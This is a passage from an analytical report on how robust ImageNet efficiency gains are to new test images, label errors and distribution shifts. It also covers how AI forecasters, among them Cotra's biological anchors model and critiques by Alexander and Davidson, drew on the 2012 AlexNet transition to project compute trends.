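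The dispute makes little difference to efficiency ratios. If two networks with equal scores on the old images lose the same amount on new ones, the compute saving of one over the other is unchanged. But the dispute greatly affects estimates of the total compute needed to reach a given accuracy on new photographs. To match AlexNet's 56.5% on ImageNetV2, a network has to score about 69% on the old images. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, this takes over 100 times as much compute as scoring 56.5% on the old images. If only 3.6 points of the drop are real, the network needs about 60% on the old images, which takes only three or four times as much.

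### Wrong labels and human accuracy

Equal accuracy can also mislead if the official labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the newest and most thorough relabelling of the validation images, found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. A third of the images should have several labels, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 categories.

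A network that always gave correct answers would therefore score at most about 88% on the official labels. ViT-G/14 scored 90.45%, so it must have matched wrong official labels on at least 2% of the images. Networks can learn such errors if the training labels contain similar ones. Correcting the labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points for networks trained on labelled images, but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models. The official labels had understated the accuracy of models that had not learned ImageNet's labelling habits.

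*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found evidence of these habits in pictures with several objects. In nearly a third of these pictures, the official label did not match the object people considered the main one, yet networks still often chose that label. Top-5 accuracy, which Hernandez and Brown used, avoids most of this problem, although it can also count real mistakes as correct on pictures with only one object. AlexNet's top-1 error of over 40% is also far larger than the share of wrong labels, so label errors are a much smaller concern for the 44-fold figure than for comparisons near 90% accuracy.

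*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) measured how well progress on the official labels carried over to ReaL, the corrected labels it introduced. The association between accuracy on the two sets had weakened over time but was still significant. By 2020, the best networks' answers agreed with ReaL more often than the original labels did.

Human accuracy provides another check on whether the new images are harder. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an earlier project that relabelled 20,000 validation images, tested people on 1,000 of them, and had five experts review the answers. About 20% of the 20,000 images had more than one valid label. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the old images and ImageNetV2. This suggests that at least part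 of the networks' drop in accuracy is a real weakness. The result is compatible with the selection argument, because a hurried worker may skip a picture that a careful person can identify.

### AlexNet and efficient networks at equal accuracy

The 44-fold saving would shrink if efficient networks lost more accuracy on new images than AlexNet did. SqueezeNet, a small network tuned to match AlexNet, allows the most direct comparison. Its two versions scored 80.4% and 80.6% top-5 on the old images and lost 11.9 and 11.6 points on the new ones. AlexNet scored 79.1% and lost 11.7 points, so there is no sign that SqueezeNet loses more accuracy on new images.

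MobileNet matched VGG-19's top-1 accuracy of 71.0% on the old images but was 1.2 points behind on the new ones. In top-5 accuracy, it went from 0.2 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. The gaps on the new images are close to the margin of error, but if they are real, they would reduce MobileNet's efficiency gain.

For other networks, Taori and colleagues provide a measure that doesn't require a partner of equal accuracy. They tested 204 networks and fitted a curve β to the 78 that had ordinary training on the contest images. For any old accuracy, β gives the expected new accuracy. A network's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and expected scores:

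effective robustness = new accuracy − β(old accuracy)

If EfficientNet-b0's effective robustness is lower than AlexNet's, it needs a higher score on the old images to match AlexNet on the new ones. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, each extra percentage point near AlexNet's accuracy takes about 40% more compute. The table adjusts the published savings at this rate, assuming that a one-point gain on the old images brings a one-point gain on the new ones.

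| Network | Published saving | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Compared with AlexNet | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | −0.28 | 0 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | +1.01 | +1.29 | 6.6 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | −0.48 | −0.20 | 23 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | −0.79 | −0.51 | 37 |

*Robustness is in percentage points. The adjusted savings are this report's estimates.*

On new images, the 44-fold saving becomes about 37-fold, and the time for the required compute to halve rises from 15.4 months to 16.1. Using the lowest plausible effect of compute in the formula gives a 31-fold saving, and a full one-point disadvantage, about the size of MobileNet's, would give 32-fold. Hernandez and Brown's choice of training schedule could change the result by more than any of these adjustments.

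The adjustment may not be real. Taori and colleagues found that the effective robustness of four copies of ResNet-50 with ordinary training ranged from −0.77 to +0.31. AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 differ in effective robustness by only half that range.

A more serious limitation is that all these scores come from fully trained networks. The released EfficientNet-b0 scores 76.5% on the old images, but Hernandez and Brown count compute only until the network matches AlexNet. There seem to be no published ImageNetV2 scores for networks stopped that early. In the closest available experiment, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on between a half and a thirty-second of the contest images. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. If stopping early has the same effect as training on less data, the adjusted figures should be about right.

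The compute needed for an extra point of accuracy is also uncertain for these short runs. Networks improve very quickly in their first passes through the training data, as Lambda's ResNet-50 did, so making up half a point at that stage might take much less than the 18% extra compute assumed for EfficientNet in the table.

### Altered pictures, sketches and unusual scenes

ImageNetV2 closely imitates the old test set, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on other kinds of photographs. Taori and colleagues also tested their networks on pictures with noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions, mostly from the ImageNet-C benchmark. AlexNet averaged 21.6% accuracy on these pictures, and SqueezeNet 1.1 averaged 20.2%, despite being slightly more accurate on clean images. A half-width ShuffleNet v2, with 60.6% accuracy on clean images, averaged 23.6%. At equal clean accuracy,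 AlexNet was therefore perhaps a point or two ahead, which would again reduce the efficiency gains only modestly.

The savings hold up much less well on adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes calculated to make a particular network fail. AlexNet averaged 24% accuracy across several such attacks, and SqueezeNet 1.1 averaged 16%. The full-width ShuffleNet v2 reached 17%, even though it was fully trained and 13 points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images. Its 25-fold saving doesn't carry over to this test because it never matched AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0 beat AlexNet with 31%, but only the fully trained version has a score, so the compute it needed to reach 24% is unknown. Adversarial robustness matters for security, but it was a poor guide to performance on unaltered new photographs. Across the networks with special training or extra data, its correlation with effective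 robustness on ImageNetV2 was about zero.

Results on unaltered pictures from other sources mostly followed the same pattern as those on ImageNetV2. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in varied scenes and shares 113 categories with ImageNet. Among ordinary networks, accuracy on the original ImageNet test explained 95% of the variation in ObjectNet scores, compared with almost 100% for ImageNetV2. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) and ImageNet-R (which includes paintings and sculptures) also roughly followed a line when plotted against ImageNet scores. Networks that did well on ImageNet usually did well on these other tests relative to other networks, though their scores were often much lower than on ImageNet.

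ImageNet-A is an exception because it includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled wrongly. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while for more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. AlexNet and an equally accurate but more efficient network would both score near zero, so the test can't reveal a difference in their efficiency. The jump in scores after ResNet-50 results from how the pictures were chosen, but someone who saw only ImageNet-A scores might mistake it for a sudden advance in image recognition.

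Among the methods Taori and colleagues compared, only training on larger and more varied datasets improved effective robustness on several kinds of unaltered images. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small, at about 1.5 points for networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images and 1.1 for NoisyStudent, whose accuracy dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The largest gain on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, was 29 points, but the extra training images may have included such works too. More training images did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M scored slightly lower on ImageNetV2 than its accuracy on the original test set predicted.

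CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text rather than on ImageNet's labels, matched an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet test images and lost far less accuracy on sketches, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The variety of its training images is a likely reason, given what Taori and colleagues found.

ImageNet accuracy understates the ability of these pretrained networks, whereas adaptive overfitting would make it overstate their ability. A CLIP model took far more compute to train than a ResNet-50 with the same ImageNet score. The extra compute made CLIP much better at recognizing pictures unlike ImageNet's, but most of it looks wasted if accuracy is measured only on ImageNet.

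## What forecasters have inferred from the 2012 transition

Forecasters have taken the rate at which the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell after 2012 and applied it to other kinds of AI. They have also treated the 2012 shift as a precedent for what might happen when a new method replaces today's. The rate is based on measurements, but the precedent is a single event whose compute-equivalent gain nobody measured.

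### A 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute

Hernandez and Brown estimated how much effective compute grew for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. According to *AI and compute*, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period. By 2018, ShuffleNet v2 had cut the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy 25-fold (the 44-fold figure came a year later). The product is

300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

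Hernandez and Brown estimated that matching the largest runs of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012 would have taken 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 run. They called this estimate "more speculative than the rest of the paper". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but nobody can observe that.

The factor of 300,000 holds by definition, because the claim covers only systems near the 2018 peak, such as the game-playing programs AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. It would be far too high for a typical milestone system. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every six months. At that rate, compute grows only about 1,300-fold in the time OpenAI's trend takes to grow 300,000-fold, and the product falls to about 32,000.

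The factor of 25 comes from image networks, but the largest training runs of 2018 were for game playing or language processing. Hernandez and Brown thought the factor was probably too low for those tasks. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years.

Multiplying the two factors also assumes the gain is the same at every scale. The 25-fold gain comes from runs of at most about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while a run 300,000 times larger than AlexNet's takes about 10²³ FLOP. If newer methods also change the slope of the scaling curve, the gain at that scale could be very different. The estimate also leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved, because it starts with AlexNet.

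### What the biological anchors report took from ImageNet

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report forecasts when a developer could afford the compute to train it.

According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, Cotra first used comparisons with biology to make six estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. The median was about 10²⁸ FLOP for the estimate based on one human brain growing to adulthood, and about 10⁴¹ FLOP for the one based on all of evolution since the first neurons. Cotra then forecast how quickly such amounts would become affordable, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

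Cotra based the forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. Cotra also cited software for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, where solving time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. A 2013 survey of six fields, including mixed-integer programming, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose slower rates than most of these data suggested. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists these rates as one halving every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological comparison. Cotra reasoned that image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so many researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody can do that for a transformative model before one exists, and building one might require progress on several partly separate problems.

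Cotra distinguished this steady progress from "breakthrough" progress, which makes something practically impossible feasible. AlexNet may be an example of a breakthrough, but the figure from Hernandez and Brown covers only the years after it. The report therefore used the rate at which convolutional networks improved, but not how much the switch to those networks had increased or reduced the compute needed.

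### Why the forecast was too slow

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. In February 2026, the writer Scott Alexander judged this about twenty years too late in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He relied on John Crox's comparison of real trends with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 1.3-fold a year and which Epoch AI estimated grew 3.0-fold.

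| Source of the rate | Halving time | Fall in required compute over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2–3.5 years | 7- to 32-fold |
| Superforecasters on ImageNet, 2024–2030 | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| Measured at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 180-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet formula | 9 months | 10,000-fold |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 7.6 months | 59,000-fold |

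*The last column extends each rate for ten years and ignores the caps that Cotra placed on total progress.*

Alexander says the error arose because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and cites later research in which the rate varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. If that research is Erdil and Besiroglu's, it supports this explanation only weakly, because nearly all of the variation they found comes from a single accuracy level above the maximum their formula allows.

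A 16-month halving time means a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3, which accounts for about 30% of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The gap between 1.7 and the later figure of 3.0 accounts for the rest, and may reflect the choice of task more than its difficulty. Hernandez and Brown's result for translation is equivalent to a 3.9-fold gain each year, so a forecaster who had started from translation instead of ImageNet would have begun above 3.0.

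Smaller disagreements about the ImageNet rate matter much less. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve by 2024 and 2030. The answers of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, imply a halving time of 1.6 years. Hadshar put this figure into Cotra's model and found that lengthening it by a factor of 1.7, to imitate Cotra's adjustment, barely changed the results. The longer halving time lowers efficiency after ten years by a factor of six, while replacing 1.3-fold with 3.0-fold annual growth raises it by a factor of about 4,000.

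Some critics questioned early on how Cotra had forecast the rate of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had relied on "one paper about ImageNet classifiers". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought her model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for such rates instead of distributions that change over time. The ImageNet evidence supports his criticism, since the interval for Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month estimate runs from 4 to 25 months.

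### The argument that a new method continues the old trend

Cotra thought a compute requirement estimated for one method was only a loose guide to the requirement for its successor. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the model to underestimate the chance of transformative AI in the long run, because researchers would probably find ways to build it that did not depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

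Alexander is more confident that the trend carries over. He argues that progress since 2020 has been smooth when measured in effective compute and that no new method has made the measure useless. He sees only two kinks in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering.

Alexander adds an argument about hardware in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from 2026. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the chips to train a new kind of model at full size almost immediately. They would also have little reason to switch while the current method keeps improving with scale. He therefore expects a new method to take over when language models stop improving, and to progress at the same rate.

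AlexNet only partly fits this account. Its graphics cards had been on sale for almost two years, so nobody had to build new hardware for it. But it used about 43 times as much compute as the best hand-engineered system, which was based on Fisher vectors, and it ran on a kind of chip that the hand-engineered systems had not used.

The growth rate of training compute also changed, from doubling every 20 months before 2010 to doubling every six months afterwards. Extending the older trend from 2010 to 2022 would have predicted growth of about 150-fold, but the actual trend gave about 17 million-fold. Alexander notes this change but sets it aside because Cotra's forecast came after it. That is a fair defence of Cotra, but it doesn't support the claim that the next change of method will leave the rate unchanged.

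The change to vision transformers in 2020 is a better example for Alexander, because the new networks ran on the same chips as ResNets and needed about half the compute to reach the same accuracy.

To estimate when a new method might arrive, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. If T years have passed since the last major advance, the chance of waiting at least t more years is

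T / (T + t)

One forecaster dates modern deep learning to 2010. He infers from the 16 years since then that the median wait for another advance of that size is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

The rule would have done badly just before deep learning. The previous advance of comparable size on Alexander's list is the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, in 1967. Applied in 2009, the rule would have given a median date of 2051 for the next advance and a 2% chance of one within a year. One miss is weak evidence, particularly when the test year was chosen because it fell just before the advance, but it does show that an advance can come decades before the rule's median date.

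### The argument that the old curve gives no answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's approach partly because he expected a change of method that would not count as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Alexander's summary compares this change to the arrival of aeroplanes, which engineers could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. Alexander replies that no such change had happened by early 2026.

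Tom Davidson stated the problem more precisely in an online exchange. A reader had objected that any increase in capability is by definition an increase in effective compute, since one can always ask how much compute the old method would need to match it. The reader then wondered whether that amount might be infinite.

Davidson replied with an imaginary method for which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If the old and new methods perform equally well at a budget C₀, the old method's compute to match the new one at budget C is therefore about

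C₀ × (C / C₀)¹⁰

Using ten times as much compute with the new method is then equivalent to using ten billion times as much with the old one. For the same systems, a forecaster who measures effective compute by the old method would report a ten-billion-fold rise, while one who measures it by the new method would report a tenfold rise, all from the added compute and none from better algorithms.

If the old method levels off, as Fisher vectors may have done, measuring by it eventually gives no number at all.

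Davidson's example also weakens the argument from smoothness. As long as the old method's accuracy keeps rising with compute, some multiple of its compute will match any improvement, so a forecaster can always describe past progress in effective compute. To predict progress, the forecaster must know the multiple in advance, and Cotra's error shows how hard that is even when the method doesn't change.

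People who expect a new method also disagree about whether it would need more or less compute. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the successor to language models will need "frighteningly little training compute". In an earlier essay quoted in *Bio Anchors*, Alexander imagined Cotra's defenders replying that the next method might need more compute than deep learning, just as deep learning needed more than the roboticist Hans Moravec had expected.

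The 2012 shift fits poorly with the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, because for years afterwards the measured networks probably needed more compute than the best hand-engineered system to match that system's accuracy. But this doesn't show how much compute hand-engineering would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which is what matters to someone forecasting a new capability.

### A gain that grew with scale

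Gundlach and colleagues made that comparison for language models, where the method changed after 2017. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one piece at a time and keep a running memory of it. The team trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million weights, and tuned the learning rate for each. They measured the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and subtracted the estimated lowest loss any model could reach.

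At a loss of 3.4 above that minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at the harder level of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. By the transformer's fitted slope, going from the easier level to the harder one takes a transformer about 27 times as much compute, so it takes an LSTM about 100 times as much. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in its budget.

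Extending the curves to typical 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77, and extending them to 2023 budgets gives a gain of 352 for an early style of transformer. By contrast, four later refinements to the transformer had about the same combined gain at every scale, since the slope hardly changed when the team removed them all at once.

Measured progress then depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

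The figures for 2017 and 2023 are less reliable than the first two because they extrapolate the curves far beyond the budgets the team tested. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Few people keep tuning a method after the field has abandoned it, so Fisher vectors have the same problem.

### What this means for image recognition

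The language-model numbers don't transfer to vision, but there too, a gain measured at one compute budget may not hold at another. If the gains of image networks had also grown 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, a 25-fold gain at AlexNet's budget would have become about 3,500-fold at a budget 300,000 times larger. Effective compute would then have risen about a billionfold instead of 7.5 million-fold. Nothing suggests that image networks followed that slope, and the vision transformer's advantage over ResNets stayed at about twofold across an almost thirtyfold range of budgets. But Hernandez and Brown's estimate depends on the gain staying constant over a range thousands of times wider.

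There seems to be no equivalent experiment for the 2012 shift. Such an experiment would train well-tuned Fisher vector systems and convolutional networks on the same images at, for example, 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. A graphics card with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could now finish the largest of these runs in 28 hours, even at 1% of its peak speed. Storing the enormous vectors and tuning an abandoned method would be harder than supplying the compute. Until someone runs the experiment, forecasters can't say whether the gain in 2012 was a constant factor, like the vision transformer's, or grew with scale, like the language transformer's.

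### Newer models of progress

Recent models of AI progress have treated the dependence on scale in different ways. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, so that their estimate would not depend on one test as the ImageNet figures do. They then related each model's score to its training compute F:

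capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much the score improves with more compute, and b measures the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The central estimates of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k give a sixfold fall each year, with a range of 1 to 50 for that factor.

Using the same k throughout assumes that better methods shift the curve without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and write that they lacked the data to test it. They also found that extrapolating from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, spread soon afterwards. This is mixed evidence for Alexander's position, because the score could still measure reasoning models but progress was faster than the old rate.

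*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues for efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. The paper models whether AI that helps with AI research could keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. The answer depends partly on how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. In logarithmic terms, 2.5-fold growth is more than twice as fast as 1.5-fold, so using the largest-scale rate instead of the small-scale rate more than doubles the estimated return to research.

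Forecasts can also depend on how a benchmark expresses its scores. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that if a score has an upper limit, as ImageNet accuracy does, the gap in scores between a developer with a fixed budget and one whose budget grows exponentially eventually closes. The result assumes that hardware and algorithms keep improving for both developers.

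Suppose one network misclassifies 10% of images and another 1%, a gap of 9 percentage points in accuracy. If both later cut their errors tenfold, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, but the first still makes ten times as many errors as the second. Someone comparing only accuracies would conclude that extra compute had stopped mattering, even though the tenfold difference still matters to anyone who loses money on each error.

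### A transition chosen because it succeeded

People study AlexNet because it won, but to estimate how often a new method overtakes an established one, or how much compute it saves, a forecaster would also need to count the challengers that failed. Image recognition had several, including Google's billion-weight network, which beat the Fisher vectors only narrowly despite using 16,000 processor cores, and the deep Fisher networks of 2013, which improved on ordinary Fisher vectors but never became the standard method. Averaging all such attempts would give a much smaller expected gain than AlexNet alone.

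The efficiency data have a similar bias. Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which people agreed AI had improved greatly. They expected similar rates of improvement on other such tasks, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks. In the 2013 survey that Cotra consulted, the author also suggested treating the results as "optimistic", partly because problems that have good measures are likely to improve faster.

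The short record before 2012 also limits what AlexNet can show about sudden progress. AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet was worth three to six years of earlier progress, but that estimate depends on a single change between two contests. Any forecast that cites AlexNet as proof that new methods do or do not bring sudden jumps depends on the same change.
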